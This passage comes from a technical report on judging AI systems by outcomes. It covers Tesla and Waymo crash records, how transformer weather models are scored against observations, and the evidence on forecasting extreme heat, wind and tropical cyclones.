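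*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 crashes in July 2026 with Tesla's driver assistance in use, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them. A report that the system was on doesn't show that it caused the crash, and calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a count.

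*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) argues from federal data that crashes have grown faster than miles. It also reports that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 one. City driving is more complex, so crashes per mile could rise even if the software stayed equally good on every type of road. Comparing each road type separately would remove part of this confound. Darkness and weather would remain, because Tesla publishes separate mileage for highways and other roads but not for night, rain or fog. The crash totals therefore add little to what the federal investigation of reduced-visibility crashes can establish about Tesla's cameras.

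Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis avoid the problem of the human driver but have a much shorter record. Compton (2026) reports in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that in July 2026 the company cited more than 380,000 miles with no "notable" incident. Even if "notable" covered every police-reportable crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 / 0.38 = 7.9 crashes per million miles. That is almost twice the human rate in the IIHS study, so the record is too short to show that the robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

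### What would link a crash record to a transformer

Waymo's record is evidence for the combination of cameras, lidar, radar, maps, planning software and a separate check on the planned path. It also reflects the remote staff who advise the cars and the limits on where and when they drive. After the flood incident, Waymo stopped its cars from using some faster roads when flooding was likely, which reduces crashes without any change to the perception network.

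Waymo itself gives lidar and radar much of the credit. The Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than with any of them missing. Waymo has a commercial interest in making that argument because its competitor Tesla relies on cameras, but it is still a reason not to apply Waymo's crash rate to a camera-only car.

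Good perception can explain only part of the difference from human drivers. An older IIHS analysis, *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes*, estimated that more accurate perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third of crashes. Preventing the rest would require the cars to prioritize safety in their driving decisions. If that estimate is roughly right, much of Waymo's 68% reduction must come from cautious driving, such as keeping to the speed limit.

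To trace a failure to its source, a company would have to record three timestamps for every crash, near miss and human takeover: when the hazard became visible to each sensor, when the network detected it, and when the car responded. A long delay before detection suggests a perception failure, while a late or wrong response after prompt detection suggests a failure in prediction or planning. Reviewers could then classify each perception error as a missed object, a late detection, a wrong position, a wrong category or an object that wasn't there.

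California has long collected reports of disengagements, in which a test car's automated system hands over control or its driver takes it. A raw count is a poor measure of safety because a cautious driver takes over more often. The reports would be more useful if companies classified disengagements by cause and published the miles driven by road type, weather and light. Driverless cars have nobody to take over, so their operators would have to classify requests for remote help and emergency stops instead.

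Even a well-coded perception error doesn't prove that attention caused it. The developer would need to replay the same sensor recordings through two networks that differ only in the part under test, such as a transformer and an equally well-trained CNN. A road trial could then assign the two versions at random to cars in the same area. If errors occur at rates $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ per million miles, the distance each version needs, in millions of miles, is roughly

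$$m=\frac{7.84\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. To detect a fall in crashes from 1.28 to 0.64 per million miles, each version would have to drive about 37 million miles. If coded perception errors were more frequent, say 10 per million miles falling to 5, about 5 million miles each would be enough. Waymo's fleet could drive that in under three weeks.

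The federal reporting system collects much less than this. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS staff had to read hundreds of crash descriptions by hand, which Teoh and colleagues call "unsustainable" as fleets grow. *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (Axios, 2026) points out that companies have no common measure for their safety claims. A buyer can still ask for the missing data in a contract, including the software version, the miles driven in each condition and the coded perception errors for that version.

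## Score transformer weather forecasts against observations

Weather models build up a test record much faster than cars do. A global model produces new forecasts several times a day, and observations show within days how far off each one was. By late 2026, transformers had beaten physics-based models on most average scores. But many of those scores compare forecasts with reanalysis data instead of instrument readings, and some of them improve when a model smooths out a storm.

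### How a transformer makes a forecast

Pangu-Weather's input describes the whole atmosphere at one moment. It includes five variables at each of 13 pressure levels: temperature, humidity, two components of the wind, and geopotential, which gives the height of a pressure surface. Four more variables at ground level bring the total to 69 global maps, or about 72 million numbers. The network also receives three fixed maps of the terrain, the soil, and where there is land or sea. It outputs the same 69 maps for a later time, and these become its next input.

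Bi and colleagues trained Pangu-Weather on hourly ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. The network received the state of the atmosphere at one hour and predicted the state a fixed time later, without solving the equations of air flow. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the difference between these predictions and ERA5.

The system uses the longest of its four time steps that fits in the remaining forecast period. A 24-hour forecast takes one step, while a 23-hour forecast takes three steps of 6 hours, one of 3 hours and two of 1 hour. Forecasts for neighbouring hours can therefore come from different chains of networks, so a user who needs hourly winds should check for sudden jumps between them.

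Aurora takes two weather states six hours apart as input, which also show how the weather is changing. Bodnar and colleagues trained it to minimise the absolute error (the unsquared size of the error).

### Three scores

Root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error and gives extra weight to large ones. For forecasts $f_i$ and true values $o_i$ at $N$ grid points,

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,(f_i-o_i)^2}$$

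The weights $w_i$ average 1 and shrink towards the poles, where grid points are closer together. Suppose a forecast is scored at only two points, and is wrong by 1°C at the equator and by 3°C at 60 degrees north. The weights are 4/3 and 2/3, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{(1.33+6)/2}=1.9$°C.

The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures whether a forecast has the right pattern of departures from normal. If $f'_i$ and $o'_i$ are the forecast and true departures,

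$$\text{ACC}=\frac{\sum_i w_i f'_i o'_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f_i'^2\;\sum_i w_i o_i'^2}}$$

Suppose one city is 4°C warmer than normal and another is 2°C colder, but the forecast was for 2°C warmer and 1°C colder. If the cities are weighted equally, the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) is $(8+2)/\sqrt{5\times20}=1$, a perfect score, even though the forecast departures from normal were only half the observed ones. A high ACC therefore doesn't show that a model gets the strength of a heatwave right.

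Ensembles need a score that takes account of all their members. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, estimate it from $S$ members $x_n$ and a true value $o$ as

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{n}|x_n-o|-\frac{1}{2S(S-1)}\sum_{n\neq m}|x_n-x_m|$$

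The first term is the members' average error, and the second, which is subtracted, grows with their spread. If three members forecast winds of 10, 14 and 18 metres per second and the true wind is 16, the score is 3.33 − 2.67 = 0.67. A narrower ensemble of 13, 14 and 15 has the same mean but scores 2 − 0.67 = 1.33, because its members all lie below the true wind.

### Why squared error rewards smoothing

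Suppose a storm raises the wind by 20 metres per second at place B, but the forecast puts the storm at place A, 100 km away. The table compares this forecast with a blurred one and with one that has no storm.

| Forecast | Extra wind at A | Extra wind at B | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp storm, 100 km off | 20 | 0 | 400 + 400 = 800 | 40 |
| Blurred over both places | 10 | 10 | 100 + 100 = 200 | 20 |
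| No storm | 0 | 0 | 0 + 400 = 400 | 20 |

The sharp forecast scores worst, even though it is the only one with a storm of the right strength. If a warning requires an extra 15 metres per second, the blurred forecast would not trigger one.

Cases like this come up constantly in training, and squared error favours the blurred forecast. If the storm is equally likely to hit A or B, a sharp forecast has a squared error of 0 half the time and 800 the other half, an average of 400, while the blurred forecast has an error of 200 every time. The blurring gets worse as the forecast goes further ahead, because the storm's possible positions spread out. Training on absolute error doesn't solve this, because with three equally likely positions, forecasting no storm at all gives the lowest expected absolute error.

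Smoothing shows up in a power spectrum, which measures how much the weather varies at each size of feature. *MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared the spectra of seven AI models with that of ERA5. For surface temperature, most of the models had too little variation at scales below about 300 to 400 km. GenCast, which generates an ensemble of forecasts, matched ERA5 closely. Aurora had too much variation at small scales, and at days 7 and 10 its winds had too little energy at larger ones. An assessor should ask for the spectrum at each forecast length, since RMSE alone can't reveal either fault.

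Ensembles avoid much of the blurring because each member can contain a sharp storm in a different place. *Probabilistic Precipitation Nowcasting with Rectified Flow Transformers* (2026) uses an ensemble to forecast rain over the next few hours. It also found that compressing rain maps, a common way to save computing time, can lose extreme values. In heavy rain, several reconstructions sampled from the compressed data varied widely, and their range included the true values, which a conventional decoder's single reconstruction missed. Averaging the members blurs the forecast again, so forecasters should look for dangerous weather in the individual members.

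### Does the spread match the error?

If an ensemble states its uncertainty correctly, the true weather behaves like one more member. Over many forecasts, the error of the ensemble mean should then match the spread, meaning the typical distance of the members from their mean:

$$\text{RMSE of the mean}\approx\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{S}}\times\text{spread}$$

With 50 members, the square root adds only 1%. If the spread is 2°C but the error is 3°C, and the errors follow a bell curve, about 19% of observed temperatures will fall outside the ensemble's 95% range. Another check is to count how often the observation exceeds every member, which should happen about once in 51 forecasts.

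*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) explains why an AI ensemble can be overconfident. Training on the CRPS matches the spread to the model's errors on its training data, but its errors on new weather are larger. Google's model compensates with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. All members of an ensemble have the same parts switched off during training but different parts in use, which widens the spread.

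An ensemble's spread could match its error on average but still be too wide on calm days and too narrow before storms, so an assessor should group the forecasts by spread and compare spread with error in each group. Most of these models are also trained on the CRPS at each grid point separately, which doesn't ensure that the values at different points are consistent with each other. A rain forecast could have the right spread in every town but the wrong spread for the total over a river basin, which matters more for flooding.

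### Results against physics-based models

The next table gives results that the models' developers reported. GEM-2, which Rauba and colleagues built at the forecasting company Salient, is a windowed transformer that produces ensemble forecasts. WeatherNext 3 is a hybrid similar to AIFS, but with 32 transformer layers instead of 16.

| Model | Type | Reference data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | Windowed transformer | ERA5, 2018 | Five-day error in 500 hPa height 11% lower than ECMWF's physics-based model |
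| Aurora | Windowed transformer | ECMWF analyses | Lower error than ECMWF's physics-based model on 92% of targets |
| Aurora | Windowed transformer | Over 13,000 stations | Lower wind and temperature errors at all lead times up to 10 days |
| GEM-2 | Windowed transformer | ERA5, mid-2023 to August 2025 | Better CRPS than the ECMWF and NOAA physics-based ensembles on all five variables, up to 40 days |
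| WeatherNext 3 | Graph–transformer hybrid | Stations left out of training | Lower temperature error than competing global models |
| FourCastNet (original) | ViT backbone with Fourier mixing in place of attention | ERA5, 2018 | Five-day error in 500 hPa height 45% higher than ECMWF's physics-based model |

The 92% for Aurora is the share of combinations of variable, height and forecast length on which it did better, and the improvement was at most 24%. ECMWF's physics-based model was better on many targets in the first hours, which matters for short-notice warnings.

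Rauba and colleagues also point out that a model can do well on ordinary scores and still miss the day's highest temperature, because many models output the temperature only every six hours. If it peaks at 36°C at 15:00, the forecasts for 12:00 and 18:00 can both be perfect without including the peak. GEM-2 therefore predicts each day's highest and lowest temperatures directly.

### Reanalysis or weather stations?

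An AI model trained on ERA5 can learn the dataset's errors, including those from the physics-based model used to produce it. If the AI model is then tested against ERA5, those errors are scored as correct.

Gupta and colleagues scored their seven models over India in 2022 against both ERA5 and 458 weather stations. The errors against the stations were 15% to 45% larger than those against ERA5, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead. Some of this gap would remain even for a perfect model, because a thermometer measures one spot while a grid cell covers an area about 28 km across. Physics-based models have the same disadvantage, so the fair test is to score both kinds of model against the same stations, as Bodnar and colleagues did.

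No architecture was best for every variable. AIFS (a hybrid) and Aurora (a transformer) forecast temperature most accurately, while FourCastNet and GraphCast, which don't use attention, forecast west-to-east wind most accurately.

Rainfall shows the problem most clearly. ERA5 uses no rainfall measurements from India, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecasts agreed more closely with ERA5's rain than with the rain gauges. Compared with the gauges, the AI models forecast too much light rain and too little moderate and heavy rain. Gauges are imperfect too, because they can under-record rain in strong winds. ERA5 tends to be too dry in the United States, and *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) warns that such a bias can pass into AI models unnoticed.

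Some evidence suggests that the choice of reference matters less for other variables. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated its tests with ECMWF's operational analyses in place of ERA5 and got broadly consistent results. However, ERA5 comes from an earlier version of the physics-based system that produces those analyses, so this is a weaker check than a comparison with station observations. For extreme heat, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that the ranking of models depended partly on the reference data.

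Better tests now exist, such as *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026), which uses station measurements and storm reports where it can and ERA5 elsewhere. But ERA5 remains the usual reference. For example, *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) both starts its forecasts from ERA5 and scores them against it. That is reasonable for comparing each model with a lower-precision copy of itself, which is the paper's purpose, but it wouldn't be enough to justify basing public warnings on a model.

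Rasp and colleagues train WeatherNext 3 directly on station data and keep 5% of the land stations out of training to test whether the model works in new places. The model had strong biases in regions with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. Adding artificial stations with values from ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses greatly reduced these biases, but it makes the model depend on analyses again in those regions, where there are few instruments to check the result.

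### Test years and development choices

A test is fair only if the developers made all their decisions before seeing the test data. Bi and colleagues reserved 2019 for such decisions and 2018, 2020 and 2021 for testing. Yet they used data from March 2018 to illustrate the advantage of 24-hour steps, a central part of their design, so the 2018 result is not completely independent of the design. The effect on the published scores is probably small, since one month can't explain an 11% improvement across a whole year. They found mostly similar behaviour in 2020 and 2021, but didn't compare their model with others for those years.

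Case studies leave more room for such choices. Bodnar and colleagues report that Aurora was the only one of four AI models to predict the sudden rise in wind during Storm Ciarán in 2023. For this storm, they ran Aurora without the extra weights they had trained for long forecasts, because leaving them out helps with extreme events. A forecaster would have to choose that setting before knowing a storm was coming.

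The version of a model in use may also differ from the one tested. Rasp and colleagues tested a version of WeatherNext 3 trained on data up to the end of 2023, while the operational version was trained on data up to June 2026. The more recent data will probably help, but the published scores for 2024 are for the older weights.

Forecasts issued in real time avoid most of these problems, since nobody can tune a model on a storm that hasn't happened yet.

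### Tropical cyclones in 2025 and 2026

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) scores its own forecasts and those of the models it uses after each season. In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compare these forecasts with the "best track", NHC's later reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. The table gives average errors for 2025, converted from nautical miles and knots. Intensity means the storm's maximum sustained wind.

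| Forecast | Type | Atlantic track, 3 days | Atlantic track, 5 days | Pacific track, 3 days | Pacific track, 5 days | Atlantic intensity, 3 days | Pacific intensity, 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Graph–transformer hybrid | 123 km | 321 km | 84 km | 162 km | 27 km/h | 24 km/h |
| ECMWF | Physics, global | 190 km | 323 km | 131 km | 252 km | 55 km/h | 38 km/h |
| NOAA GFS | Physics, global | 238 km | 671 km | 145 km | 295 km | 48 km/h | 32 km/h |
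| NOAA HAFS-A | Physics, regional | 198 km | 334 km | 158 km | 302 km | 30 km/h | 26 km/h |
| HCCA | Weighted combination of models | 162 km | 301 km | 106 km | 225 km | 33 km/h | 21 km/h |
| NHC official | Human forecasters | 151 km | 312 km | 97 km | 207 km | 27 km/h | 19 km/h |

Google's model had by far the best three-day tracks. Its five-day track error was 22% lower than the official forecast's in the eastern Pacific, but slightly higher in the Atlantic. Its three-day intensity forecasts only matched the official forecast in the Atlantic, and were less accurate than both the official forecast and HCCA in the Pacific. Five days ahead in the Pacific, its intensity error was 31 km/h, compared with 22 km/h for HAFS-A, a regional physics-based model.

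These averages come from few storms. The Atlantic five-day figures cover 59 forecasts, many made six hours apart for the same storm, and exclude the first two storms because Google's model wasn't yet available. NHC first used AI models in real time in the 2025 season, so its official forecasts don't show how well people forecast without AI.

In the strongest cyclone result for a windowed transformer, Bodnar and colleagues found that Aurora's track errors for 2022 and 2023 storms were 20% to 25% lower than those of NHC's official forecasts two to five days ahead. The result is promising, but the test was retrospective, so it doesn't show that Aurora would have delivered its forecasts in time.

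The 2026 figures are still preliminary. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, Google's five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than NHC's across the Atlantic and Pacific. HCCA was best for intensity. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists only one hurricane among the Atlantic's ten named storms, so the Atlantic provided little evidence.

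*New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports how the company HurriLab scored ensemble forecasts of that hurricane, Isaias, on both track error and agreement between members. Google's ensembles came first, followed by ECMWF's AI ensemble and then NOAA's, with both agencies' physics-based ensembles well behind. The physics-based ensembles also put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. NOAA's AI ensemble is very probably a graph network, so its lead over the physics-based ensembles suggests that the AI models' advantage doesn't depend on attention. One storm is too little evidence to rank the AI models against each other.

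A model can predict a cyclone's track well but its intensity poorly. Local 10 reports that ECMWF's AI model underestimated the strength of cyclones so much that it did worse than a forecast based only on past averages. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applies only to the single forecast so far, so the AI ensemble will probably still underestimate the strength of hurricanes.

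### What people and physics-based models contribute

NHC forecasters treat AI output as one source among several, comparing it with other models and with combinations such as HCCA, which corrects each model's known biases. They limit sudden changes between forecasts because an evacuation is hard to reverse. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the lowest average track error but jumped back and forth between runs, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official forecasts detected more cases of rapid strengthening than the models available in real time did.

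Most AI weather models, like AIFS, start from an analysis, which a forecasting centre produces by combining a short physics-based forecast with millions of observations. This process, called data assimilation, also produced the ERA5 data used to train most of these models. Aurora can't run without such an analysis.

WeatherNext 3 reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. Rasp and colleagues point out that the latest global analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old, so their model also takes in hourly satellite images. At 14:00 UTC, it uses images up to 13:00. The latest analysis is from 06:00, so the model also uses a two-hour physics-based forecast from that time. Some AI systems work directly from observations, but most of the global ones are not yet operational or are less detailed than physics-based models. A weather service that switched off its physics-based system would therefore need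 another source of analyses before its AI model could make the next forecast.

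## Test weather forecasts on extreme and unprecedented events

Forecasts matter most in weather that is rare or absent from a model's training data, but such weather hardly affects an average score. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of grid points in global climate simulations, so a model could get every cyclone wrong and still have an excellent global average.

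By late 2026, the best AI models had beaten physics-based models in several tests on rare events that resemble something in their training data. There is much less reason to trust their forecasts of a storm stronger than any similar storm they trained on.

### Why rare events are hard to test

Testing weather models only on past disasters favours models that exaggerate. Suppose ten days in 1,000 break a local heat record, and model A forecasts temperatures 3°C too low on those ten days but is right on the other 990. Model B adds 3°C to every forecast from model A. B would score perfectly on a test of the record days alone, although it is 3°C too hot on the other 990.

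Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. One remedy is to choose the cases by what the models forecast instead of by what happened. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, did this as a check on their main results. Another is to fix a threshold in advance and score every day, including the uneventful ones. The Brier score does this for events that either happen or don't:

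$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 30% gets a penalty of 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't, so exaggerating the probability increases the penalty on ordinary days.

Large counts can also mislead, because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring grid cells for several days. As a result, 100,000 records may come from a few dozen weather events. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with only the largest record per month at each location, and the ranking of the models didn't change. This removes repeats within a month at the same location, but one heatwave can still contribute records from many neighbouring cells.

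### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Nobody can collect a test set of such events, but researchers can simulate one by leaving known storms out of a model's training data. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this with the original FourCastNet, which mixes patches with Fourier transforms instead of attention.

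They made five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and trained five networks on each, starting from different random weights. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They tested all 25 networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale.

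| Training set | Removed samples | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Strengthened fairly well, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25%, none with strong tropical storms | About the same as the full set |
| No strong storms | The 25% with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, roughly Categories 3 to 5 | Barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong Pacific storms | Those with such pressures in the western Pacific | Often well below 970 hPa, even in the western Pacific |
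| No strong Atlantic storms | Those with such pressures in the North Atlantic | Often well below 970 hPa, even in the North Atlantic |

Hurricane Lee in 2023 shows how dangerous this failure could be. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the networks with full or random training data reached Category 5 strength, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and then strengthening slowly, with its pressure never falling below 980 hPa in five days. A forecaster relying on these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 hurricane, and nothing in the output would have suggested that the model was unreliable for this storm.

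When the forecasts started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, these networks weakened it towards the range they were trained on. A few individual forecasts for other storms reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation became unstable. The same networks scored about as well as the others on global weather, weaker storms and cyclone tracks, so no ordinary benchmark would have revealed the fault.

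The training data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. Those storms didn't help FourCastNet forecast strong tropical cyclones, probably because heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive storms at higher latitudes. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help. When trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific, FourCastNet did as well as the fully trained version on three of 13 storms there. Its weaker results on the other ten may reflect the smaller number of strong cyclones left in the training data, since about half of them had been in the western Pacific.

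#### Dubai's rain in 2024

The storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 fits the same pattern. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. In ERA5, rainfall around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, compared with a maximum of 33 mm there in the training data. Five days ahead, GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm. FuXi, a windowed transformer, got the time and place right but forecast less than 33 mm. ECMWF's physics-based model predicted the event well.

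The Dubai study found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. The models had trained on similar storms elsewhere between 20 and 50 degrees north that brought as much rain or more. The researchers call learning from those storms "translocation". They distinguish a regional gray swan, which is new to one place, from a global one, which is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the training data. Fine-tuning experiments and an analysis of which areas influenced the forecast supported translocation, but the researchers did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms.

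*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. Its model, StormGen, generated many storms in a range of duration and intensity that the researchers had kept out of training. But generating plausible storms is easier than predicting that a particular weather pattern will become such a storm on a given day.

### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

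Zhang and colleagues tested models trained on the usual data, so they needed events that were new to those models. For every grid cell on land outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They then searched 2020 for values beyond those limits and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

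The study compared single forecasts from Pangu-Weather, FuXi and GraphCast with those from HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model. Across all weather, the AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had lower errors at nearly every forecast length. Its lead was largest in the first few days, when a warning is most likely to trigger action. Data for 2018 gave the same result.

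The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. The models behaved as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit near the hottest value in the training data. With a hard limit at an old record of 40°C, a forecast would be 1°C too low when the temperature reached 41°C and 5°C too low when it reached 45°C. The models' apparent limits are softer, so their errors are smaller, but they grow in the same way. This matches the attenuation that Garg and colleagues measured in heatwaves and cold spells. HRES also underestimated the largest heat and wind records, but by much less, and its error for cold records stayed nearly constant.

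The AI models also forecast too few records, whereas HRES forecast about the right number. The GraphCast version used for 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, which gave it an advantage over the other AI models, but it still did worse than HRES. Since GraphCast is a graph network and the other two AI models are transformers, attention is unlikely to be the cause of their shared fault.

### Extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead

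Forecasts show more skill under a less demanding definition of an extreme, but also more false alarms. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) counted a temperature as extreme if it was at least two standard deviations above normal for the place, date and time of day. They tested single forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead during six major heat events from 2021 to 2024.

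The hit rate in the table is the share of the extremely hot land area that the model correctly predicted 10 days ahead. The last two columns compare the total hot area in the forecast with the observed area, whether or not the two overlapped.

| Model | Type | Hit rate, 10 days | Hot area forecast, 10 days | Hot area forecast, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | Physics | 37% | 139% | 139% |
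| ECMWF | Physics | Between 18% and 37% | 84% | 80% |
| AIFS | Graph–transformer hybrid | 18% | 64% | 66% |
| Pangu-Weather | Windowed transformer | Below 18% | 56% | 50% |
| FuXi | Windowed transformer | Below 18% | 47% | 24% |
| GraphCast | Graph network | Below 18% | 23% | 15% |
| Aurora | Windowed transformer | Below 18% | 20% | 75% |

NOAA's model had the best hit rate partly because it forecast extreme heat over too large an area. The result for ECMWF's physics-based model is more impressive because it correctly forecast more of the extreme heat than any AI model, even though it forecast slightly too little extreme heat overall. Within the six events, its hit rate 15 days ahead was about the same as AIFS's 10 days ahead.

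AIFS nevertheless had the lowest average temperature error in the affected regions. In six cities it cut the error by 41.5% compared with a forecast of normal temperatures for the date, while ECMWF's physics-based model cut it by 26.4%. A health service that wants to know roughly how warm the next fortnight will be might prefer AIFS, but one that opens cooling centres only above a temperature threshold would miss more of the dangerous days if it used AIFS.

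In the affected regions, at least a fifth of the extreme heat that each model forecast 15 days ahead occurred. That would be too low to justify closing schools, but high enough to justify checking staffing and supplies. The figure would probably be lower in routine use, because the researchers chose periods they knew had been hot.

### What newer models have changed

The result on record heat no longer holds for the best AI ensembles. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel and colleagues argue that Zhang and colleagues compared two different kinds of forecast. The AI forecasts were smoothed averages, while HRES is a single physical simulation that can produce any result in the range of possible outcomes. When a heat record was broken, HRES had predicted a higher temperature than the average of ECMWF's own ensemble in more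 than 80% of cases, which lowered its error on those days without making it a better forecast overall.

They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, testing two Google models, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, on heat over land in 2022. For forecasts of record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast length, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London in July 2022, the temperature was higher than any physics-based member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

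This result has three limitations. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble cut its complete misses to between 9% and 16%, as good as the AI models, though it then forecast too many records. At 5,778 weather stations, about half of the records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. The test also covered only heat, so it does not contradict the results of Zhang and colleagues for cold and wind.

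Forecasts of cyclone intensity have also improved, for models trained directly on intensity. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, the Google model that NHC forecasters used in 2025. Google trained it on global weather and on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones. In three-day forecasts, its error in maximum wind speed was about 7 km/h lower than that of HAFS, NOAA's specialised regional model.

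WeatherNext Cyclones also did better at predicting rapid intensification, when winds increase by at least 56 km/h in a day. The usual score is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. WeatherNext Cyclones raised this score from just below 0.3 to 0.5, which means it still had as many misses and false alarms combined as hits.

The model can also produce 1,000 forecasts at a time. If a disaster has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 forecasts will miss it 61% of the time ($0.99^{50}=0.61$), while an ensemble of 1,000 will almost always include it several times. A larger ensemble helps only if the model can forecast such a disaster at all. WeatherNext Cyclones had strong storms in its training data, so its success doesn't contradict the experiment with FourCastNet.

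General-purpose models still underestimate the strength of cyclones. Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 forecast positions better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the storms the researchers could compare. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. The researchers chose only storms that had formed, so the test doesn't count forecast cyclones that never appeared.

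Another approach is to train models on labelled disasters. UniExtreme (Ni, Zhang and Liu, 2025), a Swin-based model, learned from records of 18 types of extreme event in the United States. It forecasts only one hour ahead, which is useful for taking shelter from a tornado but not for evacuating a coast.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What counts as an event | Forecast | Lead time | Better on these events |
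|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Beyond every value for that place and month, 1979–2017 | Single | From 12 hours to beyond 5 days | Physics |
| Wessel and colleagues | Hotter than every value for that place, month and hour, 1979–2017 | Ensemble | 12 hours to 5 days | AI |
| Decancq and colleagues | Two standard deviations above normal | Single | 10 to 15 days | Physics for hit rate, AIFS for average error |
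| Alet and colleagues | Tropical cyclones, 2023–2025 | Ensemble | Up to 15 days | AI |

Studies use "extreme" for events of very different rarity. If temperatures follow a bell curve, about one value in 44 is at least two standard deviations above normal. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a record has to beat about 4,700 earlier values (four a day for 30 days in each of 39 years). In the study by Wessel and colleagues, each hour of the day has its own record, so a new record has to beat only about 1,200 values. An unusually warm night can therefore set a record even if it is cooler than an ordinary afternoon.

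Region matters as well. Zhang and colleagues mainly used values at 00 and 12 UTC, when they found few or no record-breaking values in South America, South-East Asia or Australia. They found more there at 06 and 18 UTC, and HRES still did better.

The reference data can change which events are in the test. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and ECMWF's operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the two Google models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The station results favour the AI models by a smaller margin (10% instead of 24% for WeatherNext 2 at three days), but they make the overall conclusion more credible.

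### Physical consistency

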